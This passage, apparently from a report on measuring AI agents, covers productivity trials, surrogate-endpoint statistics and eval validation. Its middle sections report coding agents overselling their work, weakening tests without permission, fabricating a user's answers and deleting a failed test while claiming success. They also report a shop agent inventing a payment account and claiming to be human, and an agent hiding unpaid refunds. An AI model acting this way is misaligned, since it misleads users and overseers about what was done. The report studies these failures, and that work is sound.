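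The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. Perhaps the work felt faster because it took less effort, though the evidence for that is mixed.

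Tasks done with AI also produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. A manager who counted lines would have recorded a large gain, even though the tasks took longer. The trial avoided this mistake by defining the tasks before randomly assigning them and measuring the time to finish them.

The trial was small, and the developers in it knew their large, mature projects so well that AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues say the result is consistent with AI saving a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. METR (2025) considered the finding that people are bad at estimating the speed-up much more robust than the finding that AI slows developers down.

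### Why the trial couldn't be repeated

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For ten developers from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

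METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

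A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 4 minutes on 80 of them and 80 minutes on the other 20, so the average saving is 19%. If the developer keeps those 20 out of the trial, the measured saving is 4%.

The 2025 slowdown therefore doesn't tell us how current tools affect developers' speed. METR thought AI was probably already speeding developers up more by early 2026, and the models have improved a lot since then. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

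A newer design gives everybody AI and the same task. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. With this design, participants don't have to work without AI and can't hold back tasks. But it compares two models on one task, so it doesn't measure how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

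### Success that the agent only claimed

A developer who hands over a whole task often learns how it went from the agent's summary. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, compared what agents told their users with records of what they had done in 8,600 real coding sessions. Most of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers had agreed to share their sessions with. The rest came from Transluce, a research organisation that makes tools for analysing agents.

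Claude Opus 5 acted as the judge. For each session, it listed the agent's claims about its work and looked for evidence in the output of commands and tests. It recorded "overselling" if the evidence contradicted a claim, or if the agent said it had confirmed something it never checked. The judge didn't record overselling if the agent admitted the specific gap in the same message, but a correction three turns later was too late. It also looked for "monitor evasion", which means weakening tests or reviews without the user's permission.

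A case was severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued as strongly as it could against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. Transluce's researchers read the disagreements and revised the judge's instructions.

| Behaviour | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, all cases | Transluce, severe |
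|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The severe rate for each behaviour is about 1% across all the sessions. Transluce gives it as around 2%, but that is true only of the SWE-chat sessions.

In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user about a planned feature and record the answers for other agents to follow. Its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a choice for each question, saved these choices as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user then asked where the answers had come from. In a more ordinary case, an agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted it, and then reported that the tests had been converted.

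The rates depend heavily on whose sessions are in the sample. One person accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half, possibly because that person's instructions contained explicit review rules that an agent could evade. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 78% of the SWE-chat sessions in the overselling figures, so those figures mostly describe a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

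Rare behaviour is also hard for a judge to count. If the judge wrongly called 1% of the harmless sessions severe, more than half of the severe cases of overselling would be false alarms. The second model's objections should have removed many of these. The judge probably missed some cases too, because Transluce had difficulty detecting lies by omission, such as calling a change ready to merge without mentioning that a required review never ran.

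*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked instead for moments when a developer objected to or corrected what an agent had done. It found 16,118 such episodes in 20,574 sessions, and in 22.6% of them the agent had misreported its own work. The 22.6% is a share of the problems developers complained about, so it can't be compared with Transluce's 34.7% of sessions. The two studies also overlap, since both use SWE-chat.

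Only 9.3% of the episodes had a visible resolution. Of those, the developer had to push back in 91.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems became less frequent per developer message, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. That share can grow without misreporting becoming more common. For example, it rises from 20% to 30% if there are 4 cases among 20 problems one month and 3 among 10 the next.

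### Why complaints can't give a rate

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a website by Reward Hacking in the Wild, is a searchable collection of 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. The site presents them as reports, not verified events. An AI model sorts the reports into categories that can overlap, with 43.4% under "overeagerness", 17.2% under destructive actions and 6.0% under reward hacking. The site rates 3.4% of the incidents as severe and 40.7% as causing no real damage.

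To turn user reports into an incident rate, someone would need to know how many sessions there were and what fraction of incidents users reported. Suppose two agents each misbehave in 1% of sessions. The first runs for a million sessions, and its users report one incident in a thousand, which produces 10 reports. The second runs for only 100,000 sessions, but its users often post about their work and report one incident in 50, which produces 20 reports. The second agent looks twice as bad by number of reports and twenty times as bad by reports per session, although the two are equally reliable.

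The mixture of reports is also biased toward failures that developers notice. A developer whose agent deletes a database will notice and may well write about it, but may never find out that an agent dropped a test and said everything passed. The more convincingly an agent misrepresents its work, the less likely the incident is to appear in a collection of complaints. The 3.4% is also a share of reports, while Transluce's 2% is a share of sessions, so their similarity is not evidence that the two findings agree.

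Complaints are more useful for deciding what to count. Transluce got the idea for its categories from Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, in which Ryan Greenblatt describes agents that try to look successful. Greenblatt warns that he often gives agents very difficult, hard-to-check work, which probably makes this behaviour more common and more visible than in typical use. Transluce looked for it in sessions that nobody had selected for their failures.

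### A shop with real customers

The closest real counterpart to the shop in the running example is an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Its shop began as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the office chat. According to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

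Anthropic tracked the shop's net value, which fell. The steepest drop came when a joke request for metal cubes caught on and Claudius bought a lot of them to sell for less than it had paid. Anthropic also describes mistakes that a graph of net value can't identify, since a well-run shop in a bad location could have had the same graph. Claudius passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount even though they were nearly all of its customers, announced that it would stop, and was offering discounts again within days. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. It also spent part of a day claiming to be a person in a blue blazer.

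In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius customer records, a web browser and constant access to what each item had cost. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic thinks was one of the most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. But many things changed at once, and customers had begun to tire of haggling, so it's unclear from the profits how much of the improvement came from better management.

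Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each of which gave up an item's full price. An owner who counted only discounts would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash's management.

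Even the progress reports needed checking. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a $15,000 target and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low. Revenue was also a poor target for a shop with a history of selling below cost.

The shop's profits did not reflect some risks because people stepped in. The two agents were ready to agree a fixed price for a January delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Neither plan went ahead, so neither cost the shop anything. Without supervision, the agents might have earned the same amount up to that point and then faced a legal bill.

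Project Vend is a single case, so it is evidence that certain things can go wrong but not of how often they do. Its customers were also unusual, since many worked at an AI company and deliberately tried to trick the agent.

### Three patterns in deployed systems

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, review 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which AI systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. They identify three recurring patterns:

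- Proxy displacement is treating a convenient metric as a valid measure of something complex without evidence that it is one. In an older healthcare case, an algorithm used the cost of patients' care to stand for their medical need.
- Temporal collapse is mistaking short-term performance, or performance with AI assistance, for lasting ability.
- Distributional concealment is the use of an average that hides failures in particular groups. The healthcare algorithm enrolled too few Black patients, so it is an example of this too.

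Proxy displacement is close to metric substitution, and temporal collapse includes the problem of a badly placed cut-off date. Transluce's figures show how an average can mislead. The overselling rate across all its sessions is about 22%, but the rate is much higher for the SWE-chat users than for Transluce's staff, so the average is far off for both groups.

Temporal collapse also affects the people who work with an agent. Mondal and Bhardwaj report that educational tools that help students complete tasks often fail to improve what the students remember or can apply elsewhere, and that programming assistants can weaken users' own skills over time. One of their cases, however, leaves open whether students learned anything lasting, because nobody measured whether the skills from the tutoring software carried over to other work.

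They propose measuring utility, the change in what a person can do because of the AI:

utility = capability after using the AI − capability before

The "before" can be the person's ability before they first used the AI, or their ability without it at the time of the second measurement. Suppose the shop's assistant could price 60 products out of 100 correctly before the agent arrived. A year later, the assistant gets 90 right with the agent's help and 55 without it. The agent adds 35 correct prices while it is available, but the assistant's own ability has fallen by 5. An owner who sees only the 90 correct prices will miss this decline. To blame the agent for it, the owner would also need to know how similar assistants without an agent did over the same year, because people forget things anyway.

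Mondal and Bhardwaj call the gap between benchmarks and usefulness systematic. The list of disappointing cases shows that the three patterns occur in several very different fields, but it can't establish that the gap is systematic because it can't show how often the gap occurs.

### Field and laboratory results compared

Both field and laboratory evidence show that automatic tests overstate how much work is ready to use. The maintainers in METR's study would have merged only about half of the changes that passed the tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

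Both kinds of evidence also show that agents sometimes claim success they haven't earned, but at very different rates. In the experiments with planted answers, several current models cheated in more than 30% of runs without a warning, while severe overselling occurred in under 2% of SWE-chat sessions. These figures are compatible because every workspace in those experiments held a shortcut, while many ordinary sessions offer no opportunity to cheat. Counting mild cases raises the SWE-chat rate to 34.7%, so the definition of overselling affects the rate at least as much as the setting does.

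Laboratory researchers can also check claims that field researchers have to take on trust. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent visible tests of separate features, then runs hidden tests that combine those features as a real user would. Transluce had no hidden tests for users' projects, so its judge had to rely on what each session recorded. However, real sessions largely avoid the problem of agents behaving better when they recognise a test.

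Claudius erred in the opposite direction from some agents in simulated shops. It gave away real stock to people who asked nicely, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised its simulated balance by not paying refunds. The models and instructions were different, so the contrast doesn't prove that real customers make agents generous. But Vending-Bench's simulated customers don't spend months trying to talk the agent into giving them free items, and an owner can't assume that an agent's errors in simulation will even be in the same direction as its errors in real use.

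Field measures, such as users' own opinions, can also be proxies. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. Their median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. METR attributes the difference to extra tasks that people take on because AI makes them quick, such as building an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs. Seven people gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain in value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

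Accepted work is stronger evidence than an opinion, but it is still an imperfect measure. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 44% of agent-written code survives into the final version. Some of the deleted code may have helped a developer rule out a bad idea, and some of the surviving code may be hard to maintain. Their own measure, developers' objections, misses mistakes that developers fix without comment.

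Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed work at 718 companies from the first line of code to the finished product. They compared companies that adopted AI coding agents with those that adopted them later or not at all. Agents increased the amount of code by 30% and the number of changes submitted for review by 23%. The number of tasks that went live rose slightly, possibly by chance, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

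The extra code was held up in review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision. A company that counted submitted changes would have seen a gain of nearly 25% while customers received little or nothing extra. Even the number of tasks that go live is a proxy for what the company wants, because customers may never use the new features.

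## Statistics: testing whether an early measure predicts a later outcome

A company that counts the tasks its agents deploy could check later whether customers used the new features, and so whether the count was a useful measure. Medical researchers have worked on this kind of check for decades, because a blood test takes a day but measuring patients' survival can take years. A trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s did much to make them cautious about surrogates, the early measures that stand in for later outcomes.

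### Drugs that fixed the heartbeat

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. According to *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996), people with these extra beats have almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms, and more than 200,000 Americans a year took them before anyone had tested whether they prevented deaths.

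The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomly assigned heart attack survivors to a drug or a placebo after one of the drugs had already suppressed their extra heartbeats, so the treatment had succeeded on the surrogate measure before the comparison began. The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on the placebo, according to a summary of the final analysis in NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Irregular rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. Later results showed that moricizine also raised the risk of death.

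Doctors could still use extra heartbeats to identify patients in danger, but removing the extra beats with these drugs didn't remove the danger. As Fleming and DeMets put it, "a correlate does not a surrogate make". They suggest several ways a surrogate can fail. It may be a symptom that plays no part in causing the outcome. The treatment may act only on the part of the disease that the surrogate reflects, or only on parts that it doesn't. They consider the most important to be unintended effects of the treatment that are unrelated to the disease.

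A surrogate can also predict the effect of one treatment correctly but not that of another. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and deaths by 30%.

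### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had already made the treatments part of the definition. A measurement counts as a surrogate, for a given set of treatments, if testing whether they differ in their effect on the measurement is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. Prentice turned this into a condition that researchers can check. Writing T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, it is roughly

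P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S),

with the further requirement that S helps to predict Y. Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment should add nothing.

For the shop, this means that among shops with the same cash at six months, soundness at five years does not depend on which agent ran the shop. The cheap kettles break this condition, because two shops can hold the same cash when only one of them still has refunds to pay.

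One of Prentice's examples applies to survival scores. Deaths in the first two years of a trial can stand in for deaths overall only if the treatment doesn't affect death rates after that. Likewise, days open in a six-month simulation can stand in for a shop's lifespan only if the choice of agent doesn't affect later closures. That condition probably wouldn't have held for the two simulated supermarkets that stayed open for 180 days while losing money at different rates.

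The criterion is hard to satisfy even with a sensible measure. Prentice considers a screening trial that counts advanced breast cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to meet two requirements, and a definition that meets one tends to fail the other. It has to be broad enough that women without an advanced cancer have almost no risk of dying from the disease, and narrow enough that an advanced cancer is equally deadly in screened and unscreened women.

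### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, give a simple algebraic example that fits the shop well. Half of all shops are on a busy street, which adds 10 to both cash and soundness. A random half of the shops get a new agent, which adds 1 to cash and takes 1 from soundness. Both measures also have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between cash and soundness is then

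(10² − 1) / (10² + 5) = 0.94.

Cash predicts soundness so well because it indicates which street a shop is on. The new agent still harms every shop it runs. Comparing shops on the same street would show the problem, because the correlation between cash and soundness within a street is −0.2.

The paradox can also happen when the surrogate does cause better outcomes and the treatment acts only through it. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces an invented example of this involving heart drugs, in which survival depends on having a normal heart rhythm for 30% of patients, while rhythm hardly matters for the other 70%.

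| Patients | Normal rhythm without drug | Normal rhythm with drug | Survival without drug | Survival with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm decides survival (30%) | 98% | 79% | 96% | 77% |
| Rhythm hardly matters (70%) | 2% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Everyone | 31% | 93% | 97.4% | 92.5% |

Survival would be 30 percentage points higher if everyone had a normal rhythm than if everyone had an irregular one. The drug makes normal rhythms three times as common, but it corrects the rhythms of patients who didn't need it to and disrupts those of some patients who needed a normal rhythm. This can happen even in a randomized trial of the drug, because the patients' rhythms aren't randomly assigned, and a hidden difference between patients affects both rhythm and survival.

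*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher surrogate values must go with better outcomes in both groups, the treatment must not make high surrogate values less common, and treated patients must do better than untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The example fails the third condition, because among patients with an irregular rhythm, about 97% of the untreated survive but only 10% of the treated do. But researchers would need to know who died in the treated group to notice this, and they were using the surrogate to avoid waiting for that information.

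Yin and colleagues avoid the wait by using old outcome data from untreated patients. In the basic version, they assume that the treatment acts only through the surrogate and that the size of the surrogate's effect on the outcome is known. They then calculate how large that effect must be to rule out harm. In the heart example, the threshold is 37 percentage points and the effect is 30, so the data can't exclude the paradox, even though normal rhythms are good for people.

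### From patients to trials

Another approach relies less on understanding how a treatment works and more on the surrogate's record in past trials. A researcher collects many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, then plots each trial's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the outcome. If the points lie close to a line, the surrogate has predicted treatment effects, regardless of how closely it correlates with the outcome across individual patients. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) helped establish this method. Buyse later noted, in *Validation of Surrogate Endpoints Using Meta-Analyses of Individual Patient Data*, that all versions of it need repeated measurements of treatment effects, perhaps from several independent trials.

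In October 2026, Mårten Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applied the idea to AI products. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks when a team may release a change to its system because the change did well on an "eval", an automatic test that involves no real users. The alternative is an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. The changes might be new prompts, different ways of retrieving documents or a replacement model. Schultzberg distinguishes four claims that people make when they call an eval valid:

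| Level | Claim | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The grader agrees with people about single outputs | Human labels on the same outputs |
| Cross-system | The eval ranks different models as people do | Benchmark scores set against people's preferences |
| Unit | Within one experiment, the early measure accounts for the effect on each user's outcome | Both measures taken on the same users |
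| Trial | Across past changes, effects on the eval predict effects on users | Paired results from many changes |

METR's comparison of software tests with maintainers' verdicts is evidence at the output level. The decision to release a change depends on trial-level evidence, and there is much less of that.

Schultzberg proves that Prentice's criterion, which applies at the unit level, neither implies trial-level validity nor follows from it. For example, a series of changes to the shop's agent could each be tested in many shops, with every change raising average cash by 1 or 2 units. Extra cash makes a shop sounder under some changes and less sound under others. The strength of this link varies so that each change's total effect on soundness is either +1 or −1, with equal chances whether cash rose by 1 or 2. Within each experiment, a shop's cash fully accounts for the agent's effect, so Prentice's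 criterion holds. Across experiments, however, the rise in cash doesn't predict whether a change made shops sounder, so trial-level validity fails.

For the reverse case, suppose each change raises cash and soundness by the same amount, but through separate mechanisms, and each shop's figures are noisy. Among shops with equal cash, those with the new agent are still sounder on average, so Prentice's criterion fails for every change. The owner can still learn the average effect on soundness by measuring the average effect on cash.

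### Release, reject or test

Under Schultzberg's rule, a team uses a change's eval result to estimate the chance that the change is harmful and the chance that it helps. The team releases the change if the chance of harm is at most some limit, such as 10%, rejects it if the chance that it helps is at most 10%, and otherwise runs an A/B test.

The worked example is a customer-support agent. The eval measures how often its replies would resolve a ticket correctly, and the true measure is how often customers' problems are resolved without a handover to a person or another contact within seven days. Schultzberg assumes that the two effects follow a joint bell curve across past changes. The average change raises the eval by 0.5 percentage points and real resolutions by 0.05. For a new change that raises the eval by x points,

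predicted effect on real resolutions = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5),

with a standard deviation of about 0.216 around the prediction. At x = 2.94, the prediction is 0.277, which is 1.28 standard deviations above zero. A bell curve has 10% of its area beyond that distance on the harmful side, so 2.94 points is the threshold for release. The threshold for rejection is −3.02.

With these numbers, the team releases 14% of changes and rejects 6% without an A/B test, while the other 80% still need one. About 5% of the changes released this way turn out not to help, which is below the 10% limit because most of them clear the threshold by a wide margin. The eval's true R² here is 0.6, meaning that the changes' effects on the eval account for 60% of the variation in their real effects. If R² were 0.3, the team could decide on only about 3% of changes without an A/B test.

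The rule covers only whether an effect is positive, but some choices also depend on its size. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, a treatment helps everybody, but the people whose surrogate improves most aren't those who benefit most. Say a new agent adds 5 to cash and 1 to soundness in shops on busy streets, and 3 to both in shops on quiet streets. An owner who can afford the agent in only half the shops, and chooses them by cash, picks the busy streets and gains 1 in soundness per shop, while choosing at random would gain 2 on average.

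### How noise hides a good surrogate

To use the rule, a team has to estimate R² from its past changes. Its records contain only noisy estimates of each change's effect, because the eval has a limited number of questions and the A/B test has a limited number of users.

In the support example, the true effects on the eval have a variance of 4 across past changes, and measurement error adds 1. The true effects on resolutions have a variance of 0.09, and error adds another 0.09. Real differences therefore make up 4/5, or 0.8, of the observed variance in the eval and 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, of the observed variance in resolutions. A team that correlates the recorded effects would find, on average over a long record,

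0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24,

and might give up on an eval whose true R² is 0.6.

Subtracting the known error variance from each recorded variance corrects R² for noise. R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. The squared covariance here is 0.216, and measurement error doesn't change it if the errors in the eval and the A/B test are unrelated. The recorded variances give an R² of 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24, and the corrected variances give 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

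In Schultzberg's simulations, the correction removed most of the bias, but individual estimates were still far off. With 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the typical error was 0.17. The correction does not reduce noise in the eval of the next change. Halving that noise lowers the release threshold from 2.94 points to 2.36.

An incorrect correction can make a poor eval look excellent. If the team scores the same user sessions that supply the outcome, the errors in the eval score and the outcome tend to be positively correlated. A correlation of 0.5 raised the estimated R² from 0.6 to 0.98 and pushed the share of harmful releases above the 10% limit. If the records include only changes that passed an earlier check on the eval, the correction can also subtract more variance than the records contain, and a true R² of 0.6 can be estimated as 1.

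Mixing different kinds of change can also make an eval look predictive even if it can't predict outcomes within any one kind. Suppose prompt edits change both the eval score and the outcome by −3 on average, and model replacements change both by +3, with a standard deviation of 1 within each kind. Even if the eval score and the outcome are unrelated within each kind, the R² across both kinds is 0.81. Schultzberg therefore wants teams to define the class of changes before they estimate anything. Comparing benchmark scores with people's preferences across very different models is an extreme case of this mixing. The correlation can be high even if the benchmark can't predict the effect of the next small change.

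AI judges add an error that a larger sample can't fix. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good replies from the old version but only 87% from the new one, because their style is different. It correctly fails 95% of bad replies from both. If the new version raises the true share of good replies from 63% to 65%, the share that the judge passes falls by 0.25 percentage points. Asking ten times as many questions would only make the team more confident that the new version is worse. People would need to label replies from both versions to discover the error.

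### A test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on the Upworthy Research Archive, which holds 32,487 experiments from a media website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. The analysis used 183 headline changes, each from a separate experiment. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked.

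Both measures were precise, so noise would have lowered the observed R² by only about a third from its true value. Even after correction for noise, R² was just 0.023. The fitted rule allowed a headline change to skip A/B testing only if it raised the headline's score by at least 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it required a test for all 183 changes.

This is weak evidence about evals in general, because the judge rated clarity while the outcome was clicks. A headline can attract clicks by being unclear. Schultzberg points out this mismatch and presents the case as an illustration. It does show a rule that keeps evaluators from acting on a precise but irrelevant score. The archive had only 9 to 27 changes for each kind of headline, too few to settle whether the ratings predict clicks for particular kinds.

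### Why a validated proxy stops being checkable

Once a team trusts its eval, it releases changes with high scores without an A/B test and keeps testing those with middling scores. It therefore stops collecting the evidence that justified its trust, and never learns how the untested changes affected users. Schultzberg proves that, without further checks, the data would look the same whether none of the untested changes were harmful or all of them were.

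In one simulation, from the seventh round of changes onwards, each point of true gain on the eval beyond the first 2 lowers a change's expected effect on real resolutions, as might happen if developers had started to exploit the eval. The team still releases about 19 of every 150 changes, but 31% of those released are harmful, three times the promised limit. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

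The remedy is to audit some releases at random. In the simulation, the team ran A/B tests on 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released on the eval alone, and compared the results with the rule's predictions. The audits caught the problem in 96% of runs, typically three and a half rounds after it began, and the team then went back to testing everything. Harmful releases after the break fell from 59 to 23 per run. The audits have to be random because a team that checks only suspicious changes doesn't learn the rule's overall error rate.

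Such an audit is easy for a website, which can release the change while keeping a small group of users on the old version. The shop's owner would have to leave the old agent in charge of some shops and wait for the outcome. If that takes five years, the owner will get no warning from the audit until then.

### Combining several early measures

Economists face similar delays with job-training programmes and early education, whose effects on earnings can take decades to appear. The surrogate index, which Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, trace to the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, combines several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. It needs two sets of data. The first is a historical set with background facts X, early measures S and the late outcome Y, from which researchers estimate

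h(x, s) = average Y among cases with X = x and S = s.

The second is a new experiment, which records only X, S and the treatment. The researchers calculate h for everyone in it and estimate the long-term effect as the treated group's average h minus the control group's.

Suppose the owner has old records from four equal-sized groups of human-run shops on similar streets. The owner then compares a new agent with the old one in randomly chosen shops for six months.

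| Position at six months | Old records: sound at five years | Old agent's shops | New agent's shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cash, many repeat customers | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| High cash, few repeat customers | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Low cash, many repeat customers | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Low cash, few repeat customers | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The new agent raises the share of shops with high cash from 50% to 80%. An index based on cash alone predicts that the share of sound shops will rise from 50% to 56%. An index that also includes repeat customers predicts a fall from 54% to 52%. Adding repeat customers reveals damage that cash alone misses, without a five-year wait.

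The prediction depends on three assumptions. The first is ignorability, which means that the choice of treatment is as good as random once we account for the background facts. The experiment's random assignment ensures this. The second is that the whole set of early measures meets Prentice's criterion. This is more plausible for several measures than for one, but a batch of faulty kettles would still violate it, because neither cash nor repeat custom would show the refunds to come. The third is comparability, which means that the early measures predict the late outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the old records. This assumption fails if the new agent gets its repeat customers by splitting each purchase across two visits.

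Margueritte and colleagues doubt that the index can replace the main outcome in a clinical trial. It uses facts about patients from before treatment, which regulators generally don't accept in an endpoint because people could use them to manipulate the estimated effect. Margueritte and colleagues try to learn scores based only on later measurements, but this requires further assumptions, and they show that in some cases no such score gives the right answer.

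### What carries over to agents

Every method here relies on the next change resembling past ones. Prentice thought it impractical to look for a surrogate that works for all treatments, and Schultzberg calls the equivalent assumption the strongest in the paper. The assumption is reasonable for a team that edits the same prompt every week. But a new model may differ from the last one in ways that no earlier change did, and then a plot of past replacements is little help in predicting its effect. Doctors have generalized too far from unfavorable results as well as favorable ones. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of CAST's influence, argues that they extended the trial's result to heart conditions it never studied.

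The scarcity of long-run results is probably the bigger obstacle. Schultzberg's support team has 200 past changes to learn from because its outcome arrives in seven days. A shop owner who had replaced the agent a dozen times, and knew how each replacement turned out after five years, could learn very little from those results. Even if cash at six months did not predict the five-year outcome at all, the R² from twelve pairs would exceed 0.33 about one time in twenty. The support team's seven-day outcome is also a proxy. A rule validated against it can predict an increase in resolved tickets next week, but the validation doesn't show whether the rule also predicts how many customers will stay for five years.

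Long runs of simulated shops could supply hundreds of pairs of early measurements and later outcomes in a few days. These pairs would be useful for discarding measures that fail even in a simple world, but a measure that passed would still need to be tested on real pairs.

The heart drugs did harm without being able to detect what doctors were measuring, but an agent under optimisation pressure can also search for ways to raise its measure. Each new method it finds is in effect a new treatment that past trials haven't tested. Records of agents that raised cash by selling more kettles can't validate cash as a proxy for an agent that has learned to withhold refunds.

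Developers make the problem worse when they revise a change until it passes. Schultzberg warns that if teams stop revising as soon as the eval clears the threshold, their releases cluster just above it, where the chance of harm is close to the full 10% rather than the average of 5%. Some of those changes will also have passed by luck on the latest attempt.

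## When a score should be labelled a proxy

Most evaluators of long-running agents don't have enough long-run results to validate a score as a surrogate. They can still say what the score stands in for and how good the evidence is that the two are linked.

A score should be labelled a proxy when someone uses it to support a claim about something it doesn't directly measure. For example, if an agent runs a shop, the shop's cash balance needs the label when the owner uses it to tell the bank that the agent runs the shop well, but not when the owner is only reporting how much cash the shop has.

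### Seven conditions

The list below is drawn from the evidence in the earlier sections and is not an existing standard. A score that meets any one of the conditions should be labelled a proxy.

- The outcome falls after the cut-off date. When Yuan and colleagues ran the GovSim resource game for 120 rounds, some groups collapsed after the point where an ordinary run would have counted them as survivors.
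- A known route raises the score without serving the objective. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.
- Someone trained, selected or prompted the agent on the measure. Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise its bank balance, listed unpaid refunds among its successes.
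- The score lies outside the range where anyone has checked the link. In OpenAI's experiment with a gold model, optimising harder against a small reward model could raise the gold score at first and then lower it.
- The conclusion changes with how the evaluator scores doubtful runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.
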